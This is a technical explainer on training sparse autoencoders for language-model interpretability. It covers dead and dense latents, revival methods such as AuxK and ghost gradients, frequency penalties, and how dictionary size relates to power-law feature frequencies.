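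Interpretability scores for individual latents would also need care, because a resampled latent starts out pointing at a real activation and so will fire on related tokens before it has learned anything. This is a practical concern. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

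### Ghost gradients and AuxK

Two later methods give dead latents a gradient instead of replacing them. One of them, ghost gradients, appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes. The method computes a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone and sends gradients back through it, so their weights change even though they did not fire.

A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, described a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. At least part of the benefit therefore came from extra gradients for latents that did not need reviving, so an improved loss is not by itself evidence that the revived latents learned something.

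Anthropic later stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients because, according to its training recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. But Templeton and colleagues reported that 35% and 65% of latents were dead in their two larger dictionaries.

AuxK, the method of Gao and colleagues, is a variant of ghost gradients for TopK autoencoders. At each step it first computes the error that the normal reconstruction leaves behind:

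e = x − x̂

It then selects the highest-scoring latents among those that have not fired for 10 million tokens and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of that error. The auxiliary loss is

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

which training minimises together with the main loss. Dead latents thereby learn to represent whatever the living ones miss, without altering the normal output until their scores are high enough to enter the top k.

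Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with initializing each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction, so that a latent begins by detecting the same direction it adds to the output. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in a set of comparison runs. With both, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary, which is still more than a million latents. The two percentages don't compare the same dictionary with and without the measures.

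AuxK gives no gradient to a latent whose score is negative on every input, because it applies ReLU to the dead latents' scores and such a latent then contributes nothing to ê. Simon and colleagues found that, in their artificial data, AuxK also did not make m learn the mean noticeably faster. It helped by steadying latents that still had positive scores, so that fewer of those scores fell below zero while the winners were lowering their activations.

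This explains why AuxK worked at γ of 10 to 20 but helped much less at 30 or more, where most of the affected latents had negative scores from the start. On ESM3, AuxK reduced the final death rate from about 75% to about 25%, while centring kept the rate near zero. In the worst cases among the models tested, more than 75% of latents remained dead despite AuxK.

The evidence that latents revived by AuxK are meaningful is indirect. Gao and colleagues report that a high death rate makes reconstruction substantially worse, and that most of their quality measures improve with dictionary size, but both results concern whole dictionaries rather than revived latents in particular. A latent trained on leftover error might represent a rare feature that the other latents missed, or it might reduce the error just as well by correcting small mistakes they make on many unrelated tokens.

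A researcher could separate these cases by recording which latents AuxK revives and comparing them with latents of the same frequency that never died. If the revived latents matched known properties less often, or had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different random start, they would mostly be fitting leftover reconstruction error.

### Helping latents before they die

AuxK applies only to latents that have been silent for the whole window. Ayonrinde suspects that many revived latents remain underused, and therefore extends the loss to dying latents. The formula is the same, except that ê comes from the highest-scoring dying latents. The extra gradient is meant to keep latents from dying and to help recently revived ones come into regular use.

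The loss does little harm to a latent that has learned nothing useful. But if the fitted curve is too high at the rare end, a latent that correctly represents a rare property also counts as dying, and the loss pushes it to explain errors on other tokens, which makes its meaning less clear. Checking for this would require comparing what the latents represent before and after the loss is applied, because their frequencies would rise whether or not they were useful to begin with.

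Ayonrinde also presents Feature Choice as the first training method that reliably produces no dead latents, even at large scale. Its design prevents them by requiring every latent to fire on at least one token in every batch.

Like the flat version, the Zipf version also makes latents for the rarest properties fire too often, because each must fire at least once in every batch of 1,536 tokens. A latent for a property found on one token in 100,000 would have to fire on something else in about 98.5% of batches, although these false firings might be too weak to affect the reconstruction much.

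A dead rate of zero is therefore no evidence about the latents' quality in this case. Ayonrinde reports better downstream performance, which is evidence for the method. But that performance depends mostly on frequent latents, which account for most of the firings, so it is weak evidence about the rarest ones.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Some dictionaries contain a large group of latents that are alive by any of these definitions but appear to be useless. Bricken and colleagues noticed them as a second hump in their histograms. In one dictionary, the first hump was centred near a frequency of one in 100,000 and the second near one in 10 million. They had the impression that almost all latents in the first hump were interpretable and almost none in the second were.

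In their main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. These 292 cannot be the ordinary tail of a Zipf curve. If a dictionary of that size followed the curve with a = 1 and b = 6.8, and its last latent fired once per million tokens, only 0.026 latents would be active on the average token.

Bricken and colleagues think this group of rarely firing latents is an artefact of training. More of them died when training ran longer, so some were probably already dying. In large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two humps in the frequency distribution overlapped, which sometimes made it hard to separate these latents from the others by frequency alone. Using each latent's threshold and the match between its encoder and decoder weights as well as its frequency separated the two groups clearly.

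An independent replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues had no dead latents, but more than half of its dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

Latents with the same encoder direction respond to the same inputs, apart from differences in their thresholds, so more than half of that dictionary was in effect a single detector. The dictionary's death rate was zero, which did not reveal this duplication.

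The shared direction reappeared when the replicator trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. This suggests the direction reflects something in the language model, since chance in training would have produced a different direction each time. The replicator could not work out what it represented. When the replicator forced a new autoencoder to avoid the direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

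The sparsity penalty may explain the shared encoder direction, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Each time a latent fires, the penalty moves its encoder weights away from the current activation. For latents that contribute little to the reconstruction, this is the main force on the encoder, and over many firings it pushes them all away from roughly the same average activation. The language model and its text determine that average, so it would be similar for every random start. The penalty in this type of autoencoder does not act on the decoder, which would explain why the decoder directions remained different. If this explanation is right, the shared direction should be roughly opposite to the average of the activations on which those latents fired earlier in training.

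These two cut-offs should not be applied to other dictionaries. The replication counted every latent with a frequency below one in 10,000 as ultra-low, but the interpretable hump that Bricken and colleagues described was centred at one in 100,000. The replication's cut-off would have excluded many of the latents they could interpret.

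## Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder is meant to fire on few tokens, but many dictionaries contain some that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens or more. Researchers commonly call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to explain from the text they fire on. Some researchers suspect that they are training artefacts and add a penalty to remove them. Others argue that the network itself represents some things on nearly every token, so a faithful dictionary should have dense latents.

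### How many firings are at stake

In the worked example, 31 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents (0.1%) are dense. The table shows how many of the 32 firings on an average token would disappear if the most frequent latents were removed.

| Latents removed from the top | Firings lost per token | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 31 (all dense latents) | 6.3 | 20% |
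| 100 | 10.2 | 32% |

If the dense latents were removed from a TopK autoencoder, other latents would take over their 6.3 firings per token, and the frequencies of those latents would rise by about 25% on average. If they all rose in proportion, nine more latents would fire on over 10% of tokens. Reducing each dense latent's frequency to exactly 10%, instead of removing the latent, would free 3.2 firings per token.

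### Training without the dense directions

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training, in which case they should appear whatever the activations contain. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and identified the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by those latents from every activation and trained new autoencoders on what was left.

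The new dictionaries had far fewer dense latents at both sizes. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still formed. The number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not eliminate them.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the network uses those directions. A poorly learned offset m can also make latents fire constantly, and removing the direction of the average activation would eliminate those latents too. This possibility is worth considering because *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, notes that dense latents are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector.

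### Pairs that point in opposite directions

A poorly learned offset cannot easily explain how dense latents are arranged, however. Sun and colleagues found that many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They gave each latent i the score

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)]

which is close to 1 if some other latent has almost exactly opposite encoder and decoder weights, because the product of two cosines near −1 is near 1. Two almost identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers checked for these and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 small and in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B.

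According to the workshop version, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This would be expected if the pair represented a quantity that varies around a middle value, with one latent firing for values above it and the other for values below. If a latent fired constantly only because of a bad offset, its opposite would hardly ever fire.

#### Why two latents are enough

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, found that an autoencoder does no better with more than two latents for such a quantity, even if one is reserved for a cluster of extreme values. This holds at least when the data vary along a single direction and the penalty is on the total strength of the latents.

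The reasoning is simple when the penalty is weak and the reconstruction almost exact. Each token then has a single number x, and every latent either adds its strength to the offset m or subtracts it:

x ≈ m + p − q

Here p is the total strength of the latents that add, and q is the total strength of those that subtract. If both were positive on a token, lowering both by the same amount would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the penalty. So in the best solution only one side fires on any token, and the penalty is proportional to |x − m|. A second latent on the same side doesn't help, because the penalty depends only on the total strength.

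The average of |x − m| is smallest when m is the median of x. At most half of the tokens lie above the median and at most half below it, so neither latent needs to fire on more than half of them. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value of x, that value is the median, and one latent is enough. Dorrell confirmed in simulations the switch from one latent to two. With a stronger penalty, the latents don't represent values close to m, so both fire less often.

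The limit of one half depends on the type of penalty. Sun and colleagues studied autoencoders that limit how many latents are active rather than their total strength. Suppose x is zero on 30% of tokens and spread between 1 and 10 on the rest. A penalty on strength puts m at the median and produces two latents that together fire on nearly every token. A weak penalty on the number of firings favours m = 0 and a single latent that fires on 70% of tokens.

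Dorrell cites Sun and colleagues for the observation that dense latents never fire on more than half of tokens. But Sun and colleagues give 10% to 50% as a range from earlier work, and they also mention latents that fire on more than 50%. Standard ReLU autoencoders penalise activation strength, yet their most active latent typically fires on about 99% of tokens, so real training can end up far from Dorrell's optimum. An offset far from the median would have this effect.

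#### Latents that can be negative

The argument for pairs assumes that latents cannot be negative. If they can, one latent can represent values on both sides of the median, since x ≈ m + z works for any x. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an autoencoder that allows negative latents by keeping the k scores with the largest absolute values and their signs. A two-way contrast, such as positive and negative sentiment, then needs only one latent.

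Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with showing that pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative latents, but their paper describes experiments only with JumpReLU and TopK, which don't. So far, only the theoretical argument supports the claim. Signed latents also would not make the dictionary less dense. If two paired latents fire on 40% and 45% of tokens and never together, a signed latent that replaces both fires on 85%.

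Signed latents may also make reconstruction less accurate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK on both the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Earlier work on AbsTopK had found otherwise, and the paper suggests that differences in training may explain the discrepancy.

So the split into pairs comes from the autoencoder's design, while the variation that makes them fire so often comes from the activations.

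### What dense latents respond to

To find out what this variation represents, Sun and colleagues examined one dictionary of about 16,000 latents per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. These JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent's score to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold. The researchers identified six kinds of dense latent.

| Kind | What it follows | Criterion |
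|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whichever of two topics the current passage is about | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight in the 10 directions that matter least to the output |
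| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| Principal component | Direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The least surprising of these latents track position and word class. Every token has a position, and predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the token is. Some position latents tracked paragraphs even when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, so their activity did not depend only on the number of tokens since the last line break.

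The nullspace latents have the best evidence of a function. The last step of the model converts the activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and some directions in the vector barely affect this conversion. But the model first rescales the vector according to its overall size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect on certainty.

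Context-binding latents are harder to interpret. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The verdict was "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage and in 71% when they came from other passages. The latents may mark whichever topic is current, but the researchers could not rule out that they represent a fixed abstract property that is hard to put into words.

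The kinds of dense latents vary by layer. Sentence and paragraph latents appear mostly before layer 10, and alphabet latents are dense only at the end of the model. In layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. There are also more dense latents in the last two layers, so the retraining experiment used an unusual layer. Repeating the experiment on a middle layer would show whether the result also holds for context-binding latents.

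Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the explained latents may not individually match underlying features. The workshop version found that autoencoders trained from different random starts learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. If the network represents two quantities on nearly every token, an autoencoder can reconstruct them equally well from two mixtures of them, with almost the same number of firings. The frequency of a single dense latent then partly depends on which mixture the autoencoder learned.

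### Penalising high frequencies

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in a 2025 research post. They pointed out that the usual JumpReLU penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, so it depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens costs as much as ten that fire on 5% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which makes the penalty for a latent with frequency f proportional to

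f + f²/f₀

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With f₀ at 10%, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs only a tenth more than before, while one that fires on 50% costs six times as much.

The dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency histogram almost unchanged. At the same number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but compared favourably with TopK.

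The gain in interpretability depends on how the latents' scores are averaged. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. A plain average of the scores showed no clear pattern. When the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new dictionaries tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU ones. But among dictionaries with few active latents, the Gated design scored best.

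In the worked example, the dense latents have 0.1% of the weight in a plain average of explanation scores but 20% in an average weighted by firing frequency. If they scored 0.2 and all other latents scored 0.6, the weighted average would be 0.52. If other latents took over their firings, it would rise to 0.60 even though no latent had become easier to explain. Weighting makes sense for a user who wants to understand the latents active on a typical token, but a higher weighted score doesn't show that the dictionary describes the network better.

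Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing these latents was right. They had not tested the dictionaries on practical tasks, and they worried that the penalty might divide a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. The formula supports this worry because, with f₀ at 10%, dividing a latent that fires on 50% of tokens into ten that fire on 5% each cuts the penalty by three quarters, even if the ten together represent exactly what the one did. A reader of the post objected that this could move a dictionary further from the network's real features, and one of the researchers called this plausible. Sun and colleagues also argue against such penalties and would prefer methods that can represent dense subspaces directly.

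Google DeepMind nevertheless kept the frequency penalty and used it to train every model in Gemma Scope 2, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The collection, released in December 2025, contains autoencoders and related tools for the company's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the frequency penalty as secondary to one that keeps the number of active latents near a target. An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

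McDougall and colleagues did not compare these dictionaries with ones trained without the frequency penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty degrades the Gemma 3 dictionaries. If the Gemma 3 models also encode position or adjust the confidence of their predictions on nearly every token, that information must now be spread over less frequent latents or left in the reconstruction error. To locate the position information, one could train two dictionaries on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, and try to predict a token's position from the latents and from the error. Until then, the frequent end of a Gemma Scope 2 rank-frequency curve is poor evidence of how often the network's own features occur, because the penalty limits how often latents can fire.

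## How large a dictionary or codebook needs to be

Researchers have to choose the number of latents, N, before training starts. If frequency falls roughly as 1/r, where r is a latent's frequency rank, each extra latent represents something rarer than the last, and rarer things take more text and computing time to learn. The number needed depends on how often the network's underlying features occur, which nobody knows, and on whether each feature needs only one latent.

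### One latent per feature

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* starts with a simple case in which each underlying feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and one latent reconstructs it perfectly. When a feature occurs, the loss is 1 if it has no latent and only λ, the sparsity penalty for one firing, if it has one.

Adding a latent for a feature of frequency f therefore lowers the average loss by f(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of size N has one latent for each of the N most frequent features. If f = C/r^a with a above 1, the features without a latent contribute

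C/(N + 1)^a + C/(N + 2)^a + … ≈ C/((a − 1)·N^(a−1))

to the loss, so this part of the loss falls as N^−(a−1). With a = 1.2, a dictionary has to be 32 times as large to halve it.

This calculation adds up the loss feature by feature, which works only if each latent responds to a single feature and the features' directions are at right angles to each other. The paper acknowledges that real features violate these assumptions.

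When a = 1, the sum over all ranks has no limit, so the answer depends on how many underlying features there are. With M of them, the N most frequent account for a share

(ln N + 0.577)/(ln M + 0.577)

of all feature occurrences. The table gives this share for three values of M, and for a = 1.2 with no limit on the number of features.

| Latents | a = 1, 100 million features | a = 1, 1 billion features | a = 1, 1 trillion features | a = 1.2, no limit |
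|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 58% | 52% | 39% | 89% |
| 1 million | 76% | 68% | 51% | 94% |
| 34 million | 94% | 84% | 63% | 97% |

With a = 1 and a billion features, doubling the dictionary raises the share of occurrences it covers by about 3 percentage points, whatever its size. Covering 90% of occurrences takes 119 million latents, and covering 99% takes 808 million.

The slope matters even more than the number of features. Peter and Søgaard's fitted slopes ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, and over that range the share that 32,768 latents miss falls from about half to a ninth. That range is too wide to determine a sensible N, even if latents and underlying features had the same frequencies.

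### How much text the rarest latents need

Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to N. With a = 1 and k fixed, the requirement grows slightly faster than N, because the same k firings per token are spread over more latents. The table shows how much text is needed for the rarest latent to fire 1,000 times, an arbitrary target, using k = 32 and b = 6.8 from the worked example.

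| Latents | Firings of the rarest latent per million tokens | Tokens needed for 1,000 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 116 | 8.6 million |
| 1 million | 2.6 | 390 million |
| 34 million | 0.06 | 16 billion |

The largest dictionary has 1,024 times as many latents as the smallest and needs about 1,900 times as many tokens. If a were 1.2, it would need more than 4,000 times as many.

A researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would stop much earlier. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew only as N^0.65, a 90-fold increase over the same range of sizes. Most firings come from common latents, so the average loss can level off while the rarest latents have barely begun to learn. With only 90 times as many tokens, the rarest latent in the largest dictionary would fire about a twentieth as many times during training as the rarest in the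 smallest.

It is tempting to stop training a large dictionary early because of the compute it takes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the dictionary size N times the number of training steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N², so a dictionary ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute.

Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination of dictionary size and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The best values of both grew approximately as power laws of the compute budget, but dictionary size grew somewhat faster, so the number of training tokens per latent falls as the budget grows.

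*Scaling Monosemanticity* used scaling laws to set the length of the training run for its 34-million-latent dictionary. Short training may be one reason so many of that dictionary's latents were dead. The paper also describes the loss as an imperfect proxy for its goal of finding interpretable latents. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread still uses scaling laws to set the number of training steps. That is sensible for reconstructing activations with little compute, but someone looking for rare features might do better with a smaller dictionary and longer training.

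### Which concepts get a latent

The simple model predicts that a dictionary has a latent for every feature above some frequency and none for features below it. Templeton and colleagues tested something close to this on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then explained each latent, and a human judged whether the explanation specifically named the concept as the most important part.

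They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often those names occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The counts were still imperfect, since a search for the element "lead", for example, also finds the verb.

The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have its own latent. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having one at a frequency slightly below 1/(number of living latents), and this threshold was similar across the categories. The largest dictionary had about 12 million living latents, so its threshold was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion living latents to have a 50% chance of containing one for a concept mentioned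 once in a billion tokens.

This result is useful evidence about the slope because it relies on word frequencies in text rather than on how often latents fire. The number of living latents rose about 12-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. If the underlying features follow a = 1, the threshold frequency should also fall 12-fold, compared with 19-fold for a = 1.2. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's curve by its number of living latents, the three curves approximately overlapped, which fits a = 1 better. But a 12-fold range is narrow, and they mention the connection to Zipf's law only as speculation.

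The chance that a concept had a latent rose gradually with the concept's frequency, along an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, so some fairly common concepts had no latent and some rarer ones did. Differences in strength between features would make the rise gradual.

A concept's frequency in text also differs from the firing frequency of its latent. With k = 300, the shift b has to rise from 6.8 to about 28 to keep the top latent from firing on more than 100% of tokens. The power law then implies that the rarest latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary fires about 27 times per million tokens, while a concept at that dictionary's threshold appears in text about once per million tokens. Some of this gap may arise because latents fire on descriptions of a concept as well as on its name, as the latents for countries did. The true k could also be well below 300.

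Claude 3 Sonnet and the autoencoders had very similar training data, so the experiment can't show why a rare concept might lack a latent. The autoencoder may have been trained on too few examples of the concept, or the language model may have learned only a weak representation of it. Training a new autoencoder on text that mentions selected rare concepts much more often would help separate these explanations. If latents for those concepts then appeared, the language model must already have represented them.

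A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct many more concepts than it has latents. But someone who wants to find or switch off a particular concept would prefer a latent devoted to it.

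### Features too rare to find

Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. In Anthropic's July 2024 research notes, Chris Olah uses a similar example to estimate how many features might be missing. By his count, the dictionary had about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. This suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains, most of them much rarer.

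If there were 1.3 billion features and their frequencies followed a pure power law with a = 1, the 13 million most frequent (1% of them) would make up 79% of all occurrences. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, the rarest would occur about once in 1.3 billion tokens, so seeing each of them 1,000 times would take around 1.3 trillion tokens. Training a dictionary to cover all the features would need a hundred times as many latents and a hundred times as much text as training a 13-million-latent dictionary to the same standard, so it would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

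Olah calls undiscovered features a kind of dark matter and thinks they might be the vast majority of features. Some might exist only to help the network recall particular memorised passages. He suggests that without a breakthrough it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency, but he leaves open whether a much more efficient method could lower that limit.

The coffee-shop argument shows that the network has the information, but not that it has a separate feature for every shop. It might combine features for a street, a type of business and a name, just as a dictionary can identify New York City with two broader latents. In that case, the network could have far fewer than 1.3 billion underlying features. Extending the power law that far is also doubtful, because the published fits end many orders of magnitude earlier.

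### When one feature uses many latents

So far, each feature has needed a single latent, but some features may vary in several dimensions at once. Olah's example is time within the week. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days make more sense as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for the set of points that such a feature can take.

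*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that adding latents to ReLU autoencoders trained on points from a circle could keep reducing their loss slightly, up to several dozen latents. With more latents, each fired on a shorter arc and fit it more closely. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents might therefore use them to divide a common feature more and more finely instead of representing rarer features.

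To see when this happens, suppose that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. One more latent for a feature of frequency f then lowers the average loss by about

β·f·n^−(1+β)

In the best dictionary, this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce the loss. Setting the gains equal makes n proportional to f^(1/(1+β)), or to r^(−a/(1+β)) if the frequencies follow a power law.

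If β is greater than a − 1, these numbers fall slowly with rank, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than a − 1, they fall so fast that the most frequent features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The last feature found, at rank R, has about one latent. Its share of the latents is proportional to R^(−a/(1+β)), so N·R^(−a/(1+β)) stays constant as N grows. The number of features found therefore grows only as

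R ∝ N^((1+β)/a)

With a = 1.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 32 times as large finds 11 times as many features.

The loss falls as N^−(a−1) in the first case and as N^−β in the second. Both are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the problem would not show up in the loss. A smooth scaling law, such as the ones Gao and colleagues fitted, is compatible with either case.

The paper also simulated a milder case where only the most frequent feature is a manifold and every other feature needs exactly one latent. With a = 1.5 and β far below 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

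That outcome follows from the steepness of the curve. With a = 1.5, the first feature occurs about 5 billion times as often as the three-millionth, so even a tiny improvement on the first is worth more than learning a new feature. A shallower curve gives a very different result. The table repeats the calculation for three slopes, with β = 0.05.

| a | Features found by 100 million latents | Latents used by the most frequent feature |
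|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98 million | 2 million |
| 1.2 | 57 million | 43 million |
| 1.5 | 3 million | 97 million |

### Whether real dictionaries have this problem

The paper leaves this question open because neither a nor β is known for the underlying features of a real network. Its appendix gives some clues about both.

In two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, the slope of the rank-frequency curve between ranks 100 and 10,000 was −0.74 with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 with about 32,000. These curves are flatter than those reported by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard. To produce the same average slopes over those ranks, a law with a = 1 would need a shift b of about 240 for the smaller dictionary and 670 for the larger, compared with 6.8 in Ayonrinde's fit.

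The appendix appears to be mistaken in taking the slopes to mean that a − 1 is between about 0.5 and 0.7, which would make the problem likely. Under the paper's definition, frequency falls as r^−a, so the slopes put a itself at 0.57 and 0.74. That makes a − 1 negative, so any positive β is greater than it, and the number of features found should keep growing in proportion to N.

However, a slope below 1 reduces coverage. If a billion underlying features followed these two slopes, 32,768 latents would account for only 1% to 7% of feature occurrences. This estimate is also uncertain because, according to the paper, splitting and similar effects may distort the slopes.

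The scaling laws of language models may also indicate the value of a. Under one theory, a model's loss falls with size because larger models learn rarer features, so the exponent of the scaling law should equal a − 1. Published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would imply a = 1.07 or 1.34. The paper calls this approach highly speculative.

The paper's evidence for β comes from artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a β of roughly 0.05, and on some of the higher-dimensional spheres it kept falling until there were at least 10,000 latents. If a is 1.2, a β this low would cause a mild form of the problem.

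On a hollow sphere, every example of the feature has the same strength. When strengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction, much like the opposite pairs among dense latents. Olah argues on theoretical grounds that strength should vary, because a feature that behaves linearly must be able to grow or shrink without changing its meaning. The paper describes this as probably the strongest argument that manifolds will not absorb large numbers of latents in practice.

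If a dictionary divided manifolds finely, many of its latents would point in almost the same direction as another latent. Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show little sign of this. In some of them, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary the paper examined more closely, which had about 262,000 latents, these neighbours were all dead, and many of the live latents beside them responded to single digits or letters.

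Very similar latents were more common in a dictionary for Inception-v1, an older image model, but some of these could be duplicates, which the autoencoder's penalty hardly discourages. The test could also miss manifolds that curve through many dimensions, because neighbouring points on them may lie in quite different directions.

Larger dictionaries seem to both split known features and add new ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. That increase is close to the 12-fold growth in living latents, so San Francisco's share of the dictionary stayed roughly constant. But its latents in the largest dictionary included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are separate places rather than arbitrary slices of a continuous feature. The two larger dictionaries also had earthquake latents with no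 nearby counterpart in the smallest.

### Choosing a size without knowing the number of features

Many researchers choose N by trying several sizes and inspecting the latents. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) trained autoencoders on models that outline tumours and brain structures in medical scans, and chose dictionaries with 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. Smaller dictionaries gave broad latents that were harder to interpret, while larger ones split features more but gave latents with more specific meanings. This suggests that there is no single correct size and that the choice depends on how specific the latents need to be.

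Agreement between training runs may also help in choosing a dictionary size. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should give more weight to whether separate runs learn the same features. Its TopK autoencoders scored about 0.97 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, on artificial data with as many true features as the dictionary had latents. On activations from a real language model, the score was about 0.80. In both settings, agreement depended on how frequent the features were.

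A mismatch between N and the number of features could explain part of the difference, but so could many other differences between artificial and real data. A researcher could train several dictionaries at each size and look for the size at which agreement is highest. If feature frequencies follow a power law, though, agreement may have no clear peak, because a larger dictionary always has more rare features to find and may find different ones in each run.

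A third approach is to minimise description length, the number of bits needed to record which latents are active and how strongly. If all latents were equally frequent, identifying one would take 15 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 and 20 bits in one of about a million. With a = 1, giving common latents shorter labels reduces these averages to about 10.6 and 13.4 bits. If the smaller dictionary uses k = 32 and we ignore the bits for strengths, the larger one gives a shorter description only if it reconstructs the activations equally well with k of 25 or less. Unlike the loss at a fixed k, description length penalises a dictionary that grows without reducing the number of active latents.

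### Perplexity in codebooks

Counting bits is especially natural for codebooks, because codes have no strengths. With k = 1, a code chosen on a share p of tokens conveys log₂(1/p) bits each time. The average over all tokens is the entropy,

H = Σ p·log₂(1/p)

and the perplexity is 2^H, the number of equally used codes that would carry the same information.

A codebook of 10,000 equally used codes carries 13.3 bits per token. If the codes' frequencies instead follow a power law with a = 1, the codebook carries 9.5 bits per token, as much as about 740 equally used codes. This equivalent number of codes, called the perplexity, grows slowly with the size of the codebook.

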